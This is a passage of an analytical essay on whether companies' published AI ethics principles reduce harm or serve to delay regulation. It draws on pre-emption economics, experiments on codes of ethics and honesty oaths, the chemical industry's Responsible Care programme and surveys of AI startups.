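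The European Commission released its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Metzinger responded in a newspaper article that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" (quoted in Haggstrom 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). In the same article, he called the guidelines "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*).

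His account is good evidence that industry members wanted a softer text and got one. Pachl supports his account, and anyone can check that the words are missing. But industry wasn't responsible for every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, also disappeared. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The red lines also wouldn't have bound anyone, since the whole document was voluntary.

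The group writing the EU's ethics guidelines was also supposed to advise the Commission on regulation. In November 2018 it suspended its talks on regulation because it feared the guidelines would be late. This is the clearest sign of delay, since work on ethics directly displaced work on law. The displacement may have lasted only some months, and the cause was a deadline rather than a plan to stall regulation. The EU has since passed a binding law on AI, so the guidelines did not prevent one.

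Companies may care more about what a law requires than about when it arrives. In The Intercept, Ochigame distinguishes between no regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that bans some uses, and writes that industry tends to support either of the first two. While the four cities were banning facial recognition, Microsoft was lobbying, notably in Washington state, for laws that would require tests for bias. Big companies may even prefer such a law to none, since they can afford the specialists needed to comply. On this account, principles about fairness help change the question from whether the police should use facial recognition to whether the software is equally accurate for everyone.

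In 2018, staff at the Partnership on AI, a group founded by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The draft set out minimum requirements for using such algorithms responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using them at all. Ito complained privately that the group would "water down" objections. However, the article acknowledges that none of the big member companies sold these tools. They therefore had little direct financial reason to protect them.

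### When pre-emption pays

Economists call it regulatory pre-emption when companies restrain themselves to head off stricter rules. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. If a voluntary measure would cost 20 and cut the chance of the law to 10%, the company's total expected cost would fall from 50 to 30, with 20 for the measure and 10 for the law.

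Whether the public gains depends on how much harm the voluntary measure prevents. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 100 and has a 50% chance of passing without the measure, so the public can expect a benefit of 50. With the measure, the public can expect 10 from the law plus whatever harm the measure prevents, so it breaks even if the measure prevents harm worth 40. But campaigning for the law takes money and time. If that effort is worth 15, the public can expect a net benefit of only 35 from campaigning, and a measure that persuaded people not to campaign would need to prevent harm worth only 25.

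The company could instead publish vague principles, which cost 2, prevent no harm and cut the chance of the law to 25%. Its expected cost is then 27, so it prefers the principles to the real measure, even though they are less persuasive. The public's expected benefit from the law falls from 50 to 25, and all it might get in return is the money it would have spent on campaigning.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this formally for pollution, focusing on the cost of campaigning. Companies first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much further the companies must cut. The companies then produce and sell their goods.

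Companies make voluntary cuts when organizing is moderately expensive for consumers. If organizing costs too much, consumers pose no threat, so companies have no reason to make cuts. If it costs very little, companies may find it too expensive to keep consumers out of politics, and so may not try. Subsidies for consumer campaigns could therefore leave both sides worse off if they make campaigning so easy that companies give up voluntary cuts.

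In the model's main case, companies and consumers both do better when a voluntary cut in pollution pre-empts a political fight. If consumers do fight after a voluntary cut, they lobby less hard and the law requires less, but the law weakens by less than the size of the voluntary cut. Total pollution control after a fight would therefore be higher than if companies had done nothing. If consumers could get that much by fighting and still choose not to, they must be better off than they would have been without the voluntary cut.

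Consumers lose if voluntary action weakens their threat to fight for regulation. Even when consumers and companies both gain, pollution may remain far from the best level for society. In the model, lobbying produces weaker rules than ideal, and self-regulation may produce even weaker ones.

The good result also depends on voluntary cuts being binding and visible to consumers. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that a company might build the cut into its machinery or sell an environmental group the right to dictate its production methods. Provisional AI principles aren't binding, since the company reserves the right to change them, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it follows them. An access limit built into a product comes closer to meeting both conditions, at least if outsiders can check that it is there.

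Some evidence suggests that the threat of regulation leads companies to cut pollution. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rules limited them, and Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where, by their estimate, a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. But the federal government had required public disclosure of toxic releases since 1987. The voluntary cuts depended on this mandatory reporting, and most AI principles are not backed by a similar requirement.

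Lyon argued in the Cato Institute article that pre-emption is unlikely to harm the public, since campaigners who find a voluntary measure inadequate can still turn to political action with the resources they have saved. This argument depends on campaigners discovering the inadequacy in time. If they wrongly believe that a company is testing its software, they have no reason to use those resources.

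Voluntary action can even lead to stricter laws. DuPont was the leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 an international agreement called for halving production by 1999. After new evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs entirely by 1999, and in June 1990 governments tightened the agreement to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in alternatives, so it benefited more than any other company. An AI company that is unusually good at safety testing might similarly welcome a law that forces its rivals to catch up.

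Companies also adopt voluntary measures for reasons other than heading off laws. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that governments and companies often reach voluntary agreements without a strong threat of regulation. A company's adoption of principles therefore doesn't prove that it is trying to avoid a law.

The claim about law would fail if legislators acted as soon and as strictly in fields where companies had published principles as in similar fields where they hadn't. It would be weaker still if legislators had turned the principles into binding duties over the companies' objections. Mittelstadt himself writes that the approach based on principles could count as successful if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data companies use.

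### Whether to give up on ethics

Some critics have gone further and dismissed AI ethics altogether. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) called ethical principles meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because the industry and the education system around them largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He also thought the principles divert money and effort from better responses. Lundgren (2023) replied with *In defense of ethical guidelines*.

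Munn's description fits many of the texts, but it doesn't show that they are "useless". A principle that settles no hard case can still rule out some easy ones, and a company can attach consequences to a principle that currently has none. Munn's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the charge of ethics washing, because principles that had no effect on anybody couldn't calm the public or delay a law. Both can be true only if principles don't reduce harm but do benefit the companies that publish them, and each of those claims needs evidence.

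Bietti (2020) argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that companies that use ethics as decoration reduce it to a communications tool, and that critics who sneer at ethics accept that reduction. Moral philosophy is also a way of reasoning about what people owe each other, and anyone can use it against a company. In his own complaint, for example, Metzinger made the ethical claim that fundamental rights are not negotiable. When Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked him whether insisting on ethical standards was perhaps the wrong direction, he said no and called the basic European idea exactly right.

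Wagner also wanted to keep ethics, and he proposed minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. Whoever writes one should involve the people affected early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, and explain how they reach decisions. They should also keep a stable list of standards and justify choosing them, make sure that ethics doesn't replace human rights, and say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. Google's 2018 principles failed at least the oversight criterion, as EFF complained at the time. Any provisional text will also have trouble meeting the criterion of a stable list.

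## Experiments on codes of ethics and voluntary measures

Experiments avoid the main difficulty in comparing companies that publish principles with companies that don't, because researchers randomly choose who reads a code of ethics or hears about a voluntary measure. But researchers have mostly experimented on individuals rather than companies, so their results bear on only two steps in the arguments: whether reading a code changes what someone decides, and whether hearing about a voluntary measure makes people less supportive of binding rules.

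### Software developers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, says its code of ethics is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest learned that the ACM code was, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

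Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. Seven came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier experiment on business students. The researchers preferred scenarios that had divided people in a pilot, because they reasoned that people don't need a code when the right answer is obvious.

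They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page, and excluding the two who did neither did not change the result.

One scenario resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an inspection. According to the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the ACM code (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). The group that had seen the code did slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the difference. In another scenario, nearly all the students refused to copy company code onto a personal hard drive whether or not they had seen the ACM code, so seeing it could hardly have improved their answers.

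The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If half the professionals would choose the better action without a code, then by a standard calculation the code would have to raise that share by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in a single scenario. A gain of 10 points would be worthwhile for a page of text, but the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it, and less after the researchers' correction for testing 11 scenarios. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results.

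The comparison group had also heard that their new employer had strong ethical standards, which is roughly what a vague set of principles conveys. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general assurance, and it provides little evidence about whether the assurance itself has an effect.

McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. This count can mislead because researchers and journals may be less likely to publish null results. In a news release from NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, called keeping the code up to date "an admirable thing" but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

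In the experiment, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, a significant difference from the other students. Perhaps a vivid example of the consequences works better than a list of duties. But the students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

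### Honesty pledges and moral reminders

Experiments on honesty have an advantage over scenarios because participants can actually cheat for money. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked people to find pairs of numbers that add up to ten and let some of them report their own scores. Among those who could cheat, people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed on average 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than people who first recalled ten books. In a second experiment, students at MIT and Yale signed a statement that the task fell under their university's honour system. Cheating largely disappeared, even though neither university had such a system.

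Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) later organized a *Registered Replication Report* on the Ten Commandments experiment, in which many laboratories followed one protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than the others, a difference consistent with no effect. The replication did not test the honour statement, so it does not refute the earlier result in which even a fictitious code of ethics seemed to work.

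A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of at the bottom, and some government agencies changed their forms accordingly. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit in six studies with almost 5,800 people, and the original authors took part in the work. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment with a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Both papers concerned where to put the signature, so neither shows whether signing helps at all.

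More recent evidence suggests that honesty oaths sometimes change behavior. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a tax game for real money. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The ACM experiment probably could not have detected an effect of that size on developers' choices.

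An oath is a person's own promise about something they will do minutes later, whereas a company's principles are usually written by someone else and apply to decisions months away. A company that wanted to use the tax-game result might therefore ask the manager approving a release to declare in writing that the team ran the required test and that the version passed. Such a declaration is closer to a safeguard than to a principle, and the company would still have to try several wordings, because roughly half the oaths failed.

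### Moral licensing

If codes have only a small good effect, a small bad one could cancel it. One possible source of harm is moral licensing, the extra leeway people allow themselves after doing something good. In an experiment reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), participants who had been able to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job, apparently because they had already shown that they were not sexist.

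*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if one person who had just done something good and one who hadn't were picked at random, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Even that estimate is probably too high. The studies averaged about 81 people each, while an experiment would need more than 300 for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, and the review found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two statistical corrections for this bias. One put the effect at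 roughly zero and the other at 0.18.

*Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) also reports three failed attempts to reproduce the finding that buyers of "green" products cheat more afterwards. Moral licensing may be real in some settings, but it is too uncertain to be a strong argument against company principles, especially since the people who write them are often not the people who later decide whether to release a product.

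### Voluntary measures and support for regulation

Experiments give better support to the claim that voluntary measures reduce demand for law. The best known are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Michael Tomz and Benoît Monin. The economic theory of pre-emption assumes that consumers weigh up whether a political fight is worth the effort. Malhotra, Tomz and Monin instead asked people directly, in separate experiments on voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from the conservation group Audubon. Participants responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies limit their own pollution.

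Modest programmes weakened demand for strict rules in all three groups, even among the activists, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

Company AI principles only partly resemble these programmes. Many large AI companies have published principles, which might reassure people as full industry membership did. But each company wrote its own, so readers may not see them as a joint effort.

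It is also unclear whether the participants were making a mistake. If companies voluntarily remove part of the pollution, a strict law has less left to remove, so a sensible person might support it less. To show that support fell too far, an experimenter would have to compare the fall with the harm the programme prevented.

Voluntary action can also increase support for legislation. A company that changes its practice draws attention to the problem, and some people may conclude that the law should require the same of everyone. Experiments have found that announcing changes in corporate practice can have this effect, depending on participants' politics. The results for environmental programmes may therefore not carry over to every industry or audience.

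### What researchers have tested on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tested whether seeing a company's AI pledge makes people trust the company more or want less regulation. Several recent studies address related questions.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Reassuring information about AI can therefore weaken support for regulation, at least immediately after people read it. But these messages were about the technology's effects, and readers might be more sceptical of a company vouching for itself.

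In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of US adults said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another third didn't know enough to judge, and they might be easier to persuade.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey to examine trust more closely. People who trusted AI companies more tended to support regulation less, but the link with support for stronger regulation was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. If principles reduce demand for strict rules, they may do so by making AI seem less dangerous. A survey can't establish this, though, because people who already dislike regulation may be more willing to trust companies.

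People may also fail to punish companies that exaggerate. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) found in an experiment with 401 people that falsely denying the use of AI led to harsher moral judgments, but falsely boasting of it did not. Although overstating AI use differs from overstating ethics, if people react the same way to both, a company risks little by publishing principles it doesn't follow. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that certification labels increase adoption of AI through trust, which leaves open whether a company's unverified statement would have the same effect.

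Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing one group a company's principles, a second group the same principles with independently checked test results, and a third group neither, then measuring each group's support for regulation. If the principles alone lowered support about as much as the principles with checked results did, that would be good evidence that principles reassure people without making them safer. Repeating the test with a sentence saying that the company may revise its principles would show whether readers notice that a promise is provisional.

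### How far the results carry over

The developers in the ACM experiment spent minutes on scenarios and lost nothing by choosing ethically. In a company, a code can also work without changing anyone's private opinion, because an engineer can quote it to a head of safety who has the power to stop a launch. An experiment on individuals reading alone cannot detect that effect, so its null result is weak evidence about a review process with real authority. Studies of actual firms are better able to detect it, though they have difficulty establishing cause. On the other hand, a real lead developer also has a deadline and a manager to please, which may make writing test-evading software more tempting than it looked on a questionnaire.

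Survey answers about regulation also may not predict political action well. Participants usually answer right after reading about a voluntary measure, before campaigners can criticize it, whereas voters choose between candidates on many issues. Support for AI rules also starts from a high level. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of possible AI policies, and found that citizens generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation. In the United States, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 65% of respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. If company pledges moved ten percentage points of support from required to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 55% to 32%.

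The experiment on officials is especially relevant to the claim about law, because a few officials can shelve a bill that most voters want. A shift of that size could therefore matter more among them. But an official who tells a researcher that a strict rule is unnecessary may still vote for it a year later, after an accident or a few hundred letters of complaint.

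## Studies of firms that adopt codes and principles

Researchers have studied what codes and principles do inside companies by measuring companies' performance over several years, surveying companies or searching what they publish, and interviewing the staff responsible for ethics. The best measurements come from American chemical plants, because the plants must report their toxic releases.

### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

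The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, the programme that Lyon described, in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company that cleaned up alone could do little for its reputation. The association therefore required all members to adopt ten guiding principles, such as prioritising health, safety and the environment in planning, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

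King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members then cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996, so they could see what companies did before and during the programme. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

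King and Lenox weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and total pounds would have been misleading. A chemical counted more if a smaller spill of it requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

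To allow for each plant's size and what it made, they also estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each sector and year. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that norm. Suppose the norm is 50 units and a plant emits 70. If the norm falls to 40 the next year and the plant emits 60, it has cut its pollution by 14% but is still 20 units above the norm.

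The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sectors, and to work in dirtier sectors. Between 1990 and 1996 they also improved more slowly relative to their peers than non-members did. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

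Before Responsible Care began in 1990, members and non-members had been cutting their emissions at similar rates, after adjusting for differences such as size. After it began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Measured by plant instead of by company, the figures were 13 and 6. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' progress, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than non-members.

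Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member could have published an accurate chart of its own falling emissions, and readers might well have credited Responsible Care. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Recognizing that the members' improvement was unremarkable required comparing them with non-members.

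King and Lenox's study has weaknesses. Its models explained little of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and they may already have made the cheap reductions.

The programme may have helped mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined, and so led those companies to clean up. In that case, the programme might have reduced total pollution even though its members did no better than before. The same shift in attention would have taken pressure off members, as critics of voluntary codes fear. The emissions data can't separate these effects.

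Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate about voluntary pollution programmes in general, in which some economists find them quite effective and others find them useless or harmful. They place King and Lenox's study in the second group, along with *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. If that assumption holds, it is harder to attribute the poor results to the kind of company that joined.

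### Joining without improving

Responsible Care's codes specified activities rather than results and required little that an outsider could check. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association wrote in one publication that companies "move at the pace that's right for them". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of industry executives, and competition law limited how far they could punish one another.

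Without penalties, a company has good reason to leave self-regulation to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Suppose a company spends $10 million cutting pollution, and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $50 million. If the industry has 100 companies of equal size, the company gets back only $500,000. A company with 30% of the industry would get back $15 million, so it would gain even if no other company acted. This fits King and Lenox's finding that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join.

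Dirty companies joined for a different reason. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made companies look alike, so campaigners had more trouble telling which ones deserved attention. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, and it works only while outsiders can't easily measure what each company does.

The association expected its members to influence one another, and it held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could share methods and embarrass the laggards. This resembles the creeping commitment that Haack and colleagues described among the Equator banks. But the chemical data measure what companies released, not just how they talked, and members did not improve faster than non-members despite several years of meetings and gentle pressure.

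The programme eventually became stricter. By 1998 industry leaders were publicly calling its results disappointing. By 2002, according to a defender quoted in the Duke Chronicle, a new management system had replaced the old codes, and members had to have a third party verify their security measures. In 2005 the programme required independent certification of every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cited a federal government report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's improvement.

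This is better evidence than the emissions figures that loose principles can be a first step, though certification for every participant took about sixteen years to arrive.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a voluntary body of American nuclear power companies, has a much better reputation. Joseph Rees studied it for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

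The institute assessed its members' plants and could report a bad result to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection. King and Lenox report that the institute had chosen to do so twice. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees described the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Although there were only two disclosures, an operator that knew about them had reason to fix a problem before the institute reported it.

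Suppose a plant manager could save $5 million by postponing a repair. Under Responsible Care, the company would report on itself, and the worst likely consequence would be an awkward meeting. If the nuclear institute found the problem, the manager would have to consider the risk of a shutdown. If a shutdown would cost $200 million, even a 3% chance of one would have an expected cost of $6 million, so the repair would be worth making.

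King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who must be independent enough to punish a company and know enough to recognize when it deserves punishment. In his later article for the Tuck School of Business, King also listed forums where members can negotiate new rules, so he didn't think enforcement was enough by itself.

Comparing two industries can't show how much the penalties contributed. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, so they could watch one another more easily. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. AI companies compete hard, and in that respect they look more like the chemical industry.

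The AI principles that companies published from 2016 onwards generally required even less than Responsible Care, which at least gave chemical companies a common code and made them report on it every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no public register like the one for toxic releases, so researchers have mostly had to rely on what the companies tell them.

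### A survey of AI startups

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021. They contacted 3,790 companies and received 225 replies, a response rate of about 6%. Their main tables cover 160 companies, of which 93 (58%) said they had a set of ethical AI principles.

The researchers asked startups with AI ethics principles whether they had ever turned down business, stopped using certain training data or dismissed an employee because of those principles. These questions are useful because each action requires a startup to give something up. More than half reported at least one such action.

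The published figures for each action conflict, however. An earlier report by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, *Ethics and AI Startups*, gives percentages that don't match the counts in the 2022 paper:

| Action taken because of the principles | Earlier report, share of startups with principles | 2022 paper, number of startups | That number as a share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 9% | 37 | 40% |
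| Stopped using some training data | 28% | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 30% | 10 | 11% |

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels for lost business and dismissals, since it would be odd for startups to fire people over their principles three times as often as they turned down customers. The 2022 paper repeats the 9% and 30% in a chart of companies by size, but its chart by region shows 34% turning down business and 5% dismissing an employee. The percentages by size also seem to cover only the larger startups, which would explain why they don't match the counts even with the labels swapped back. The claim that only 9% of startups with principles had turned down business is therefore probably wrong, and 40% is the better estimate.

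Even so, the 40% figure for startups that replied may be very different from the figure for all AI startups with principles. People who are proud of their company's ethics may be more willing to answer questions about it. For instance, if startups with principles were twice as likely to reply as the others, a true share of 41% would have shown up in the survey as 58%. The researchers' statistical correction for non-response relied on the companies' age and location, so it couldn't correct for how much they cared about ethics.

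Startups that shared data with other technology firms were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. They were also more likely to have acted on them, by about 23 points for turning down business, 15 points for dropping training data, and 10 points for dismissing someone. Some of the difference in actions is expected, because the analysis included startups without principles, which couldn't have acted on them. If 40% of startups with principles turn down business, whether or not they share data, then a 23-point difference in having principles would produce a difference of only about 9 points in turning down business. The actual difference was about 23 points, so startups that shared data also seem to have acted on their principles more often.

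A large technology company may require its partners to behave well, or it may choose partners that already do. The survey asked about everything at one time, so the researchers can't tell which came first and make no causal claim. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a qualitative study of AI startups, also found that institutional pressures and constraints within companies influenced how entrepreneurs built their models and responded to regulation. If startups adopt principles mainly because partners demand them, those principles may mostly record what the partners require.

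Startups with experience of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, were also about 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of those principles. But the survey counted deleting data to comply with the GDPR as one form of experience, so a startup that deleted one set of customer records might have answered yes to both questions. The law may have caused some of the deletions that startups attributed to their principles.

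The survey has a more basic problem as evidence that principles work. Bessen and colleagues asked only companies with AI principles whether they had given something up because of them. A startup without AI principles may also have refused a customer because its founder disliked the project, but the survey would have missed this. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have credited their principles for decisions they would have made anyway.

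Other questions went to every company, which allows a comparison between those with and without principles. In the conference version of the work, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) report that startups with principles were more likely to train staff about unconscious bias, hire women and people from ethnic minorities as programmers, seek expert advice and look for more diverse data. The principles may not have caused these differences, since a founder who cares about bias might both write principles and pay for the training.

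Startups without AI ethics principles were more likely than those with them to say that data was the most important resource in their market. Companies may avoid promising to be careful with data when keeping the promise would hurt their business most. If so, the companies whose promises would matter most are the least likely to make them, and a high overall adoption rate is less reassuring than it looks.

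*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reported results from a larger sample of 376 startups, with a response rate of 8%. The share with principles was almost the same, at 59%. Having principles was not related to receiving more funding, but taking costly actions, such as dropping data and turning down business, was. Investors may have learned to ignore statements that anyone can publish and to look at what a company gives up. Promising startups may also both attract investors and be able to afford to refuse a customer.

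### What larger companies had put in place

Of the 24 companies in de Laat's 2021 review, 19 had stated their own principles. The other five had only joined the Partnership on AI, whose members declare a commitment to its tenets.

Seven of the 24, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing about carrying out their principles. In all, 14 had announced no concrete change in how they governed their AI work, and two more had only made their teams more diverse. The remaining eight had set up a committee or similar body to oversee AI ethics. Of these, only SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind also had a group of outside advisers. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook had no such group, which de Laat thought showed little willingness to give other parts of society any influence.

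Half of the companies had produced no training or tools. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done the most. IBM, for example, published software that lets a developer measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. It includes about ten techniques for reducing the difference by changing the training data, the model or its predictions. A bank could use such software to check whether a lending model rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another.

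Releasing software for measuring bias goes well beyond publishing a statement. But even if IBM's software is excellent, banks can still approve models without running it. De Laat also notes that companies have commercial reasons to give such tools away, because the tools may attract customers or become the standard that others build on.

The work also concentrated on principles that engineers can turn into code, especially fairness, explainability, security and privacy. That fits the preference for technical solutions that Jobin and colleagues found in the private sector. A company can measure whether a lending model is biased and still have no process for deciding whether to sell it to a particular customer. Microsoft had gone further than most in reviewing such decisions, with an Office of Responsible AI that reviewed sensitive uses such as facial recognition.

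A web search such as de Laat's can understate or overstate what companies do, because a company may test its products carefully without announcing it, or announce a committee that rarely meets. De Laat's counts are best read as a record of what companies were willing to disclose. They suggest that publishing principles was a poor predictor of whether a company would disclose anything else.

Amazon's conduct also makes it harder to credit the principles. It was one of the five companies on de Laat's list with no AI principles of its own, yet it did something similar when Microsoft and IBM stepped back from selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020. Bessen and colleagues cite the episode as an example of large firms turning down business that conflicts with their principles. Since Amazon acted at about the same time without principles of its own, some pressure common to all three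 companies seems a better explanation. Microsoft's and IBM's principles may still have made the decision easier to defend internally.

### What ethics managers said

In *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?*, Hirsch and Turner (2023) described research at Ohio State University that included interviews with 23 managers responsible for AI ethics at major companies. The interviews ran from late 2017 to early 2019, when many companies were publishing their first principles. Some of the managers were privacy officers or lawyers, and others had the newer title of data ethics officer.

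The managers first looked to published AI principles for guidance, especially those based on bioethics or human rights, but found that they weren't enough. The principles were open to different interpretations and could conflict, as Whittlestone and colleagues also argued. One manager said they had tried to turn human rights principles into questions that developers could ask themselves as they built a system, but "stopped after 34 pages of questions."

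If each page had 15 questions and each question took five minutes, a developer would need more than 42 hours to answer them, about a working week. A team with a launch date would probably tick the boxes without thinking, or ignore the document. A shorter list would be easier to use, but someone would have to decide which questions to leave out, and nothing in the principles indicates which ones matter most.

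The managers turned instead to procedures for making decisions. Some companies appointed an officer to run an ethics programme or an internal committee to decide hard cases. Others required data scientists to fill in checklists, consulted academics and former regulators, or assessed a system's likely effects in advance, as companies already do for privacy and the environment. Hirsch and Turner thought some of these arrangements were clearly inadequate and others were more helpful, though still in development.

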